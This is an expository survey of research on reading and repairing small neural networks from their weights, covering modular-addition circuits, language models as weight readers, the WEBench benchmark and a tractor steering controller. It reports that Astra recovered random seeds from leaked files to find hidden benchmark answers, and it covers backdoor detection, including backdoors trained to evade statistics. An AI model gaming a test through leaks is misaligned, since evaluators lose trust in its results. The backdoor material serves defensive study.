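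Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that they had trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both methods place the inputs on circles, so a reader who looked only at the input weights would not see the difference.

The Clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do. The Pizza only averages the two points and works from the midpoint. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add to 4, as do 0 and 4, and both midpoints lie toward 2 o'clock. The numbers 6 and 10 also add to 4 on the clock, but their midpoint lies toward 8 o'clock, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. The network only needs to identify the line. It can treat the two sides alike by taking absolute values, which pairs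 of ReLU units do easily.

The score for answer c shows where this method is weak:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks to zero when the inputs lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. Using several circles reduces this problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of answers right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

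Zhong and colleagues identified the method by examining outputs and gradients as well as weights. In the network that used averaging, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Without another formula to test, a 75% fit might have looked encouraging. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others arranged their inputs along lines or more complicated curves.

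### Attempts to unify the readings

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks all carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

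A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split up in this way. McCracken and colleagues show that each hidden unit instead responds to a set of answers that lie near one another on a circle arranged to suit the unit's frequency. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it.

The theory makes a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, provided that

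m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of 90% and a margin of one-tenth, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus 100 times larger needs only nine. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

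*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through geometry. A pair of points, one on each of two circles, corresponds to a single point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition maps that surface onto a single circle, and the paper hypothesizes that different architectures break this one map into different intermediate steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in another kind of network, one that generates its answers as images. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks arranged numbers in a circle.

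The unified description helps predict what a newly trained network will contain. But to predict which pairs a particular network is likely to get wrong, one still has to find out whether it multiplies or averages, since only averaging has trouble with opposite inputs.

Researchers extended the trigonometric reading to networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. But McCracken and colleagues recount that a later team trained networks under identical conditions and found that they worked differently. Close reading has succeeded in explaining how networks do modular addition, but it took several groups and involved at least one mistake, even though the task comes from elementary arithmetic.

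### Turning recurrent networks into code

An automatic method can avoid some of that labour if the goal is only a runnable program. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, a system that trains a small recurrent network on a task and turns it into Python code. It converts the network's continuous hidden states into whole numbers or bits, records how each state and input lead to the next state, and searches for a short formula that reproduces these transitions.

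For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a one, so its hidden states should fall into two groups, however complicated its weights look. MIPS can replace the groups with 0 and 1 and find the rule for the next carry. It solved 32 of the 62 tasks it was tested on, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which wrote programs without using a trained network, solved 30.

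The method depends on hidden states that form a discrete pattern. The units that track a running maximum in AlgZoo can take any value from zero upward, so there is no finite list of states to record. A program that gives the right answers is a design rule in the sense Yin and colleagues needed, but it may not reproduce the network's rare mistakes.

Language models have improved since GPT-4's release in 2023, removing most of the practical reason to extract code from a trained network. An engineer who wants code for a simple, well-defined task can ask a current model to write it, and ARC notes that language models can easily perform AlgZoo's tasks. Language models have also begun to read weights directly, including constructed weights. Extracting code is still worthwhile when the network has learned something its owner can't specify, as the chip arbiter had.

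### How much of this engineers need

By an engineer's standard, the work on the 432-parameter network is already a success, because it led to a better network. ARC read five of the original network's units, recognized a useful idea and built a larger network, with 22 hidden units and 726 parameters, that makes about a fifth as many mistakes. Yin and colleagues stopped at a similar point with their arbiter, without explaining the asymmetry between its ports.

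The gap between the two standards is easy to measure in the ten-parameter network. More than half of its 40 bits were used to establish how closely two pairs of coefficients match. That match determines how often the trained network fails, but someone building a replacement doesn't need to know it, because they can make the coefficients equal by setting every weight to 1 or −1. The signs of the weights, and a guess that their sizes should be equal, are enough for a perfect design.

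The stricter standard matters when the network itself has to stay in use. Engineers who replace a controller with a new rule can test the rule and ignore the old weights. If they can't find a rule that performs as well, they have to keep the network, and they need to know how it will behave in situations too rare to turn up in testing. A partial reading may miss the part of the network that determines this behavior. ARC is mainly interested in estimating the probability of such rare events, and it expects that even partial success could be useful in practice.

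A complete explanation might not help with design. ARC thinks the structure of most neural networks is too complex for a person to understand fully, so it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, even if they are as long and unreadable as the network. An engineer could use such an explanation to learn how often a controller will fail, but still have no rule to replace the controller with.

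## How well language models read small networks

The people who read the arbiter, the robot controllers and AlgZoo's networks all needed time and expertise, and a language model might supply both. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra could describe what small networks did from their weights alone, repair failing networks and write new ones. They called this weight-space programming, in which a language model reads or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent, the usual training method.

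The post covered two kinds of reading. In some experiments, Astra received the weights as printed numbers and had to answer in a single reply, with no calculator. In others, it could write Python to analyse the weights and sometimes run the network a limited number of times. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the post's summary did not clearly distinguish the two. A model with Python can multiply large matrices exactly, but a model without tools has to do all the arithmetic itself, so success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other.

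### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

Takehi and colleagues trained four networks by reinforcement learning to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10×10 grid. Each square had five inputs, which the prompt labelled as agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. The prompt did not list possible games. Without tools, Astra named all four games correctly, and it was 99% confident about Breakout.

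The labels made this much easier. The network had five inputs for each of 100 squares and 32 hidden units in its first layer, so 16,000 of its 17,253 parameters, about 93%, were attached directly to a labelled square on the board, such as "agent, bottom row, fourth column". The number of remaining parameters is consistent with a second layer of 32 hidden units, five outputs and the biases.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that the task needs little calculation. Three lines of Python turn the first-layer weights into a heat map much like the one Yin and colleagues used for their arbiter, with a 10×10 grid for each of the five labels. For Breakout, the agent's large weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the weights on moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke thinks a person shown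 the heat maps without titles could name at least three of the games.

The heat map partly reflects where objects appeared during training, because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the agent never visits a square, the agent weights for that square receive no updates. This pattern can be enough to identify the game, but it doesn't show how the network plays. An engineer looking for a design rule already knows the task and wants to find the strategy.

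Takehi and colleagues also tested Astra on three diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Each had 23,824 weights and drew filled circles, squares or triangles. Astra named all three shapes but sketched them as outlines. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the output layer connects hidden units to individual pixels, so its weights already resemble pictures. Maier considers both experiments weaker evidence than the repairs and the newly written networks, partly because they rest on only seven correct answers.

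Other models can do the same task. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran the published prompts on a model small enough for a laptop. The model identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with stated confidences of 72%, 75% and 88%. To identify Pac-Man, it took 46 minutes and wrote more than 43,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning.

Finding a picture in a long list of numbers takes computation. Eam and Skye (2026) tested Astra's visual reasoning in *What Did Astra See?* because it had drawn a map of the Pac-Man maze from a network's weights. They gave it the raw colour values of an image 94 pixels wide, without the dimensions or any description. To line up the rows, Astra had to work out that a new one began every 282 numbers. It correctly guessed that the image was a jack of spades. The image came from Wikipedia, so familiarity may have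 helped.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, removed the labelled grid by training four networks to play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no positions on a board. Kundu then gave the networks' weights to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, without tools. All four networks had the same number of inputs and outputs, so Claude could not identify the game from their shape. Claude named three of the four games, and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. But researchers have published lists of which byte stores which object's coordinates in each game, so Claude could have matched the bytes with large weights to lists it had memorized.

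Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognized all of them as untrained. It was worse at identifying what a network had learned from. For networks that performed simple control tasks, 47 of 56 answers named the standard task with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network. For diffusion models that drew simple shapes, 11 of 21 answers were handwritten digits, a much more common subject for such models. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognizes or knows how to build, but relies on prior expectations about training data.

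### Separating reading from recognition

A language model that correctly describes a network may have read its weights or guessed what someone would probably train. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) uses controls designed to distinguish the two. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no tools, and the prompt did not name the dataset or its classes.

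One dataset was CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Claude found this division in the signs of the last layer's weights and named the dataset with 90% confidence. But it could have recognized CIFAR-10 from the image size, the ten outputs and the grouping, and then filled in the class names from memory.

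Ahmed therefore made two altered versions of the network:

| Version | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Vehicles moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights shuffled within each array | 7.8% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

Moving the vehicle classes changes only the numbering of the outputs. A reader who had traced visual features from the pixels to the outputs would still recognize the moved classes as vehicles. Claude found the new group, which shows that it had read the numbers. But it then named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, calling automobile and truck "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

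Shuffling keeps the shape of every array and the values in it, but destroys the computation. If part of an answer stays the same after shuffling, the model could have produced it without understanding how the weights fit together. Claude noticed that the division between vehicles and animals was missing and lowered its confidence, but still chose CIFAR-10, partly because it is so common. It did not realize that the weights had been shuffled. There was only one run of each control, so the confidence figures are only illustrative, but nine wrong pairs in a single answer are hard to explain if Claude was tracing features through the network.

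*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) uses a simpler control, which removes only the weights from the prompt. If the answers are equally good without them, the reader didn't need the weights. Another version replaces the weights with the name of the correct shape, to check that the reader can follow the instructions and choose the matching option from a menu.

Claude did make some precise deductions in Ahmed's tests. Normalization layers, which rescale signals inside a network, store a running estimate of each signal's variance. In the software Ahmed used, the estimate starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each update. For a signal that hardly varies, the estimate after three updates is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude saw values near 0.729 in one network and correctly inferred that the network had been trained for only about three steps.

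Claude's deduction that some networks were trained on greyscale images was less secure. The software draws each first-layer weight at random between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or about ±0.192, because each filter has 27 weights (three colour channels on a 3×3 patch). If the images are grey, the three channels are identical, so matching weights receive identical updates and the difference between them stays at its starting value, which is at most 0.385. Claude found no larger difference in networks trained on Japanese characters and correctly ruled out colour images, but then misidentified the characters as MNIST, a better-known dataset of handwritten digits. Two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit, because their weights had barely moved, so staying below it does not prove that the images were grey.

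Claude's most revealing mistake involved a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly identified a feature that responded to green and favoured output 4. But it believed, with 70% confidence, that the network classified CIFAR-10 animals, so it concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when the class was trees.

Claude said it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. In one case it examined 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for a class grew steadily weaker from the top of the image to the bottom, but across all 78 units the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. Ahmed describes this kind of reading as local arithmetic combined with expectations about datasets. But following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be infeasible for any reader, and Ahmed never asked Claude to calculate the network's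 output for a specific image, which would have directly tested whether it could trace the computation.

*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) describes a test without a familiar dataset, using a network with 51 unnamed inputs and two hidden layers. During training, one input revealed the answer with some noise added, so the network learned to rely on it. At test time, that input was pure noise. Language models saw only the weights and had to find that input and disable it. They were compared with two simple statistical methods of choosing the input, by the largest first-layer weights or by the largest |w₃W₂W₁|, Olden's signed sum extended to a second hidden layer. The language models did not beat a one-line statistic, so for an engineer without named inputs, the old scoring methods would have been cheaper and at least as good.

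### A language model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for these tasks. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a much smaller language model, with 3 billion parameters, to read transformers of about 2,000 parameters. A learned layer converted each row of a weight matrix into a single token, rather than digits, with a tag to show which matrix it came from. Each training step used a new target network, so the language model could not succeed by memorizing one.

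Kabra and colleagues began by teaching the reader to predict a target network's output for a given input. It first had to learn the dot product, the weighted sum each unit computes. Its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%.

Combining several such operations was much harder. When the reader had to reproduce two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. The target network adds the result of these operations to the original signal, and a classifier that used only the original signal would score 45.1%. The reader had learned to use only that signal and ignore the weights it was supposed to read.

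Kabra and colleagues then had the language model process each of the five sets of weights in a separate pass, while ordinary code applied the curves and the normalization and combined the results. Accuracy on networks the model had not seen rose to 99.0%. The model could extract the necessary information from each matrix but could not carry out all the steps alone. Ahmed's results with Claude follow a similar pattern, although the two models received the weights in different forms.

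Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer 17 types of question about a network's weights, such as whether it had dead neurons, and used it to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a network and sets off with a particular input, called a trigger. The networks it was trained on had various harmless defects but no backdoors. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

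| Backdoor | Hand-made weight statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Very weak training signal | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic detects unusually strong weights along one route through the attention layer. It works well when the backdoor uses that route but is nearly useless when the trigger is at the end of the input, because the signal can then bypass the route. The trained reader is more consistent, which matters when the type of attack is unknown.

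The reader still raises too many false alarms. In tests with the trigger at the start, it caught 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had such a backdoor, it would catch about nine and raise about 198 false alarms. It detects signs that tend to accompany a backdoor but doesn't identify the input that triggers the backdoor. Its results may help an auditor decide which networks to examine first, but they don't give an engineer a design rule.

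Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks made detection worse overall, with an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.81 across the four types. Kabra and colleagues explain that most of the diagnostic questions are about statistics of the weights and don't require the calculations this version had learned.

### WEBench and reading with analysis programs

A reader with a computer doesn't need to do long calculations by hand. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) examines language models as auditors of clinical networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents the Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench), the largest test of what language models can do with computation.

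WEBench has 210 tasks in 56 families. They cover ten operations, three of which analyse a network: reading a property from it, diagnosing a fault, and verifying a claim about it. The other seven create or change networks. An earlier benchmark, *WeightBench* (2026), had 42 tasks, each at one level of difficulty. In most WEBench families, the tasks get harder step by step as one factor changes, such as the amount of damage to a network. Every task has at least three scored instances, usually with different networks.

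For each instance, Astra started a new conversation with a task description and any weight files. It could write and run Python programs, but had no internet access or feedback from the hidden test. It could run a network at most 50 times, and could not get around that limit by writing a program to calculate the network's response to a specific input. It could not train anything or adjust an answer to reduce an error measured on a network's outputs.

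Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tried to make both passes and failures meaningful. They checked that every instance had a correct answer, that guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, that the files didn't leak the answer, and that a fixed set of simple methods failed. They counted a miss as a failure only if someone had shown that a permitted method could solve that instance.

Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored instances, or 83%. Because instances in the same family resemble one another, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 75% to 91%. The pass rate excludes another 149 misses because nobody had demonstrated a permitted solution to those instances. Including them would lower it to 76%.

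What determined the correct answer made a large difference:

| Operation | Weights alone | Weights and a stated statistical model | Behaviour on unseen real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 65 of 126 |
| Diagnose | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | No tasks |
| Verify | 15 of 15 | No tasks | 32 of 57 |
| The seven that create or change networks | 384 of 384 | 137 of 139 | 417 of 559 |
| All ten | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 |

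Some questions about a network can be answered from its weights alone, such as what its largest output is when each input can range from −1 to 1. Astra could prove its answer to that question in exact fractions. How a classifier treats dog photographs depends on what dog photographs look like as well as on the weights.

Astra also passed all 478 instances with constructed weights, which a program had written to carry out a known computation. Some of these were hard to read by eye. One generator combined several counters with a small state machine (a system that moves between a fixed set of states), then shuffled and rescaled the hidden units to hide the design. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. The other two came from a task with no weights, in which Astra had to write a photo classifier from the names of the classes.

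The high score on constructed weights therefore doesn't mean that Astra could have explained the trained network in AlgZoo, where the desired computation was equally well defined but training had only approximated it. Astra failed only 6% of the time with learned weights but no unseen data, and 31% of the time with both.

### Reading a cycle longer than any simulation

In one reading task, a recurrent network of about 20 units contains six counters, each of which returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. The network's four outputs depend on combinations of these counters, and Astra had to find exactly how many steps pass before each output repeats its pattern. Some cycles are longer than 10¹³ steps, but a single permitted run shows only 1,024.

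Suppose one counter has a period of 7, another has a period of 10, and an output switches on when they reach 3 and 6. If both start at zero, the output first switches on at step t, where

t leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7

t leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 10

The smallest solution is 66. Since 7 and 10 have no common factor, the Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees exactly one solution in every 70 steps. The output therefore switches on at steps 66, 136, 206 and so on.

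Multiplying the counters' periods does not always give the output's period. If the counters had periods of 4 and 6 and had to reach 1 and 2 on the same step, that step number would have to be both odd and even, so the output would never switch on. A reader has to know the conditions on each output as well as the periods.

Astra read the periods and conditions from the weights, wrote them as a set of remainder equations and solved them. Six counters with periods near 150 and no common factors give a cycle of more than 10¹³ steps, but the calculation is no harder than for a short cycle. Astra solved all 20 instances without running the network. ARC hopes to gain this advantage from mechanistic estimates. Here, though, a program had put the structure into the weights, and Astra only had to find it.

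### What stored statistics reveal about missing data

Weights normally don't show which inputs occur in practice, but normalization layers are a partial exception. In one task, Astra had to adapt a photo classifier to damaged photographs without seeing any photographs. Each 2×2 block of pixels has 12 colour values, and between 3 and 7 of them were missing.

The classifier's first normalization layer had stored the variance of each of 96 filters over the training photographs. A filter's output is a weighted sum of colour values, so its variance depends on how much those values vary and how they vary together. For a filter that adds two values a and b with weights p and q:

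variance = p² Var(a) + q² Var(b) + 2pq Cov(a, b)

Suppose a filter that reads only a has a variance of 4, one that reads only b has a variance of 9, and one that adds them has a variance of 23. The covariance of a and b is then (23 − 4 − 9)/2 = 5. If b is missing, the best linear estimate of b from a is b's average plus 5/4 of a's deviation from its own average.

Astra solved 96 equations of this kind to recover how the colour values varied together. It then worked out how to estimate each missing value from the remaining ones and built the estimates into the first layer. It passed 49 of 50 instances. The technique could also help a person reading a heat map, because stored variances can show whether an input signal varies enough for its large weights to matter.

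### Why averaging two classes fails

Astra failed all ten instances of a task that looks much simpler. A classifier recognized 20 dog and cat breeds, and Astra had to rewrite its last layer, without any photographs, so that it recognized ten pairs of similar breeds. In that layer, each breed had its own row of weights on the features that earlier layers had found in the image. Astra averaged the two rows in each pair or used a blend close to the average.

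A small example shows why. Suppose a photograph of breed A has two features, with values of 3 and 1, and the task is to combine A with B and C with D:

| Breed or pair | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −1 | 8 |
| B | −1, 3 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 5 |
| A and B, averaged | 1, 1 | 4 |
| C and D, averaged | 1.5, 0.5 | 5 |
| A and B, larger of each weight | 3, 3 | 12 |
| C and D, larger of each weight | 2, 2 | 8 |

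The original classifier correctly chooses A. After averaging, B's low score reduces the pair's combined score, and the classifier chooses the wrong pair. A photograph shows one breed, so the new class should score highly if either breed does.

Taking the larger of each pair of weights comes closer to this. The features were never negative, so a larger weight can't lower the score, and the new class always scores at least as high as either breed in it. The rule can fail because it can also raise a rival pair's score, but it passed eight of the ten instances. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra only that the features were never negative, Astra found the rule on its own and also passed eight.

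They report that in the other failures they examined, Astra also relied on a false assumption and either did not check it or used a check that couldn't expose it. On tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of instances when it never ran a network and 20% when it ran one at least once. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that running the network would have prevented the failures.

In a reading task similar to Ahmed's experiment with reordered outputs, Astra had to match the shuffled outputs of a 12-breed classifier to the breed names. It passed only 2 of 12 instances when given at most three of the names. Astra relied on similarities between weights, so swapping two look-alike breeds was enough to make an answer wrong. Even with Python, it still had difficulty working out what an unlabelled output meant.

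Astra passed four of five instances of an early version of the naming task, but the files accidentally contained traces of the random numbers used to create the networks. Across several task families, Astra tried 25 times to recover the random number generator's starting value and succeeded 15 times. It could then reconstruct the initial weights and find the hidden answers. This method was impressive mathematics, but it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt the task, Astra passed none of five instances.

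### The improvement from Astra to Astra 6.2

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also gave 30 instances to seven other language models. They chose one task for each operation and the three instances of it on which Astra had done worst. Nine instances used constructed weights and 15 depended on unseen photographs:

| Model | All 30 instances | Constructed weights (9) | Unseen photographs (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
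| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 9 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 9 | 14 |

Three models with downloadable weights passed 20% or fewer, though one of them had trouble using the test's required format.

The rise from 43% to 97% exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The original Astra would probably have done better on a second attempt, because a model's worst results usually include some bad luck, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani did not rerun it. It had passed 59% of all the scored instances of the same ten tasks. The newer model still solved 16 of the 17 selected instances that the original Astra had failed, including 13 of the 14 that depended on unseen photographs, so those failures did not reflect a fixed limit on what a language model can learn from weights.

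## Repairing a controller as a test of the reading

Someone who reads a faulty network correctly should be able to say which weights to change and what the network will do afterwards. Anyone can then make the change and check the prediction. This is a stricter test than naming the game a network plays, because no one can tell from familiar labels how large a weight should be.

A repair can also succeed for other reasons. An editor who tests many changes may find a good one by trial and error, and an editor who already knows how to do the task can overwrite the trained weights with a new controller. A repair is better evidence of a reading if the editor had few attempts and kept most of the network, and better still if the editor stated the effect before someone measured it.

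### Repairs that add a new controller

Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a network of 171,664 weights that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra had no tools and could reply only once. It changed about 6,000 weights, or 3.5%, and the car then backed up and jumped over the obstacle in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Kundu, the edit built a second pathway through a few units in each layer. This pathway shuts off when the car is past the ramp, and the original network controls the car from then on.

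Astra had no opportunity to search, but its success doesn't show that it found the weights at fault. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports a second repair of the same policy under the same conditions, in which Claude Opus 5.5 changed only 387 parameters, making the edit easier to inspect than Astra's larger one. Since edits of such different sizes both worked, neither can be the only way to correct the trained weights.

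Kundu tried one-reply repairs on two other controllers, again with Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, a car in a valley must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out, but the trained policy always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude correctly explained that the policy always favoured pushing right and that the engine was too weak to climb the hill directly. All five of its edits reached the flag in at least 99.9% of episodes. Each edit turned one hidden unit into tanh(1000v), or in one case tanh(10,000v), where v is the car's velocity. At a speed of 0.01, this unit is close to 1 when the car moves right and close to −1 when it moves left, so it works as a switch. The rest of the edit made the car push in whichever direction it was already moving, overriding what the network had learned.

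That is a textbook rule for this task. The other controller kept a moon lander hovering until time ran out. To fix it, Claude rebuilt from memory a hand-written controller that comes with the simulator. With Claude's best edit, the lander landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes. Kundu calls these results "grafted controllers, not repairs". Claude drew on the weights to diagnose the faults, but its fixes came mostly from knowledge of the task.

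An edit can also depend on what the network has already learned. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) describes a robot policy that could perform a task but failed when the instruction was worded differently. Astra changed less than 0.004% of the policy's parameters, and success on new wordings rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit only changed which words triggered an existing skill, so it would have been useless without the trained network.

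### A tractor with slower steering

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) examined repairs more closely, in a 253-parameter network that steers a tractor along a path of straight lines and arcs. The network is small enough to print in full, and control theory offers an independent way to calculate what an edit should do.

Every 0.05 seconds, the network receives the stretch of path the tractor is on and the next three stretches, each at most 4 metres long. Nine numbers describe each stretch as seen from the tractor: the coordinates of its two ends, the sine and cosine of its starting direction, its curvature, its length, and a flag for whether it is real path or an extension past the path's end. An encoder with two layers of four tanh units reduces these nine numbers to four. All four stretches go through the same encoder, so encoding them takes only 60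 parameters.

The resulting 16 values join six others: the measured angle of the front wheels, the angle the controller has commanded, and the network's own last four outputs. Eight hidden units combine these 22 inputs into a single number f, using the other 193 parameters. The network then calculates f again for the mirror image of the scene, with left and right exchanged, and outputs

u = tanh(½[f(scene) − f(mirror image)])

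An output of 1 turns the wheels left at 15 degrees per second, and −1 turns them right at the same rate. If f is 0.8 for a scene and −0.4 for its mirror image, u is tanh(0.6) = 0.54, or about 8 degrees per second to the left. For the mirrored scene, u is −0.54, so the tractor handles left and right bends identically. Anything that contributes equally to both values of f, such as the output bias, cancels out.

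Oksanen trained the network by reinforcement learning for a simulated tractor with quick steering. The wheels began to respond 0.2 seconds after a command and turned most of the way to the commanded angle in another 0.2 seconds. On the real research tractor, the AMX G-trac, these times are 0.45 and 0.75 seconds. The network's record of its last four outputs covers only 0.2 seconds, less than half of the G-trac's initial delay. In a simulation of the G-trac, which is also longer than the first tractor, the network let the tractor stray more than 2 metres from the path on 352 of 512 test paths.

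### Checking the reading with control theory

When the tractor is close to a straight path, small errors change the tanh units almost in proportion, and the whole network reduces to a weighted sum. Oksanen calculated its coefficients, or gains, by automatic differentiation. Leaving out the last four outputs, the trained network computes approximately

−2.40e − 6.81ψ − 2.00δ − 2.36r

before the final tanh. Here e is the tractor's distance to the left of the path in metres, ψ is its heading error, δ is the measured wheel angle and r is the commanded angle, all three in radians. Combining this formula with the equations of the tractor gives the linearised loop, which predicts whether a small error will die out or grow. Its damping ratio is 0 if an oscillation never dies out and 1 if the tractor returns to the path without overshooting. The damping ratio of the trained network on the G-trac was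 0.

The formula also helps explain the fault. Once the steering has settled, δ and r are equal and the output is zero, so the wheel angle must be −0.55e − 1.56ψ. If the tractor is 10 centimetres left of the path, the network steers the wheels towards about 3.2 degrees to the right. With slow steering, the wheels reach that angle late and are still turned when the tractor crosses the path, so it overshoots.

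Oksanen tested whether Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could do this kind of analysis without running code. Both calculated a network's gains correctly to two or three digits. When asked whether each input raised or lowered each hidden unit, both got 89 of 96 signs right. Both also judged correctly, in every case, whether closed loops on four simulated tractors would be stable.

In another test, the models had to identify how each parameter affected stability. Both correctly set aside the output bias and the four encoder weights on curvature, which is zero on a straight path. Astra judged all 248 of the other parameters correctly, and Fable judged 227 correctly. In an earlier test, Astra had declined to judge almost every parameter individually because the effect of one weight depends on the rest of the loop.

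Each model took each test once, on an earlier network with the same architecture as the one the models later repaired. The tests show that the models could do the necessary calculations, but not that the repairs relied on those calculations. The curvature weights also show a limit of the linearised loop, which does not describe how the network handles bends.

### Repairs with and without a simulator

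Ten separate runs of Fable received the weights, the equations of the tractor and a recording of one failed drive, and each proposed one repair without testing it. All ten correctly identified an oscillation caused by the wheels lagging behind the commanded angle. Two of the repairs eliminated every failure on the test paths, five improved the network, and three made it worse.

The diagnosis came from the recording and was not precise enough to determine the repair. Fable knew that the loop needed more damping but often misjudged how to change the weights to get it. Oksanen found that the higher the damping ratio was after an edit, the fewer failures there were, with a rank correlation of −0.98.

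In longer sessions, Astra and Fable could each submit up to 25 proposals. After every proposal they received its results on 64 simulated paths and a recording of its worst moment. Oksanen compared them with an evolution strategy, which repeatedly adds random noise to all the weights and keeps any change that helps, and with pure pursuit, a standard method that steers toward a point a fixed distance ahead on the path. The score is the average sideways error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths:

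| Controller | Simulation used to make it | Score (lower is better) | Failures on 512 new paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for the other tractor | None on the G-trac | 190.5 | 352 |
| Same network, output rescaled | 25 evaluations | 97.8 | 170 |
| Evolution strategy, median of five runs | 25 evaluations | 15.4 | 1 to 28 |
| Evolution strategy, median of five runs | 1,000 evaluations | 10.0 | 1 to 9 |
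| Fable's repair | 25 evaluations | 9.4 | 1 |
| Astra's repair | 25 evaluations | 7.8 | 0 |
| Pure pursuit | 12 distances tried | 7.0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from the trained network | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 |

Both language models did better than the typical evolution run with the same number of evaluations. But the best of the five evolution runs, which involved no reading of the weights, matched Fable's score of 9.4. If Oksanen had reported only that a language model fixed the controller in 25 attempts, random search could reasonably have explained the result.

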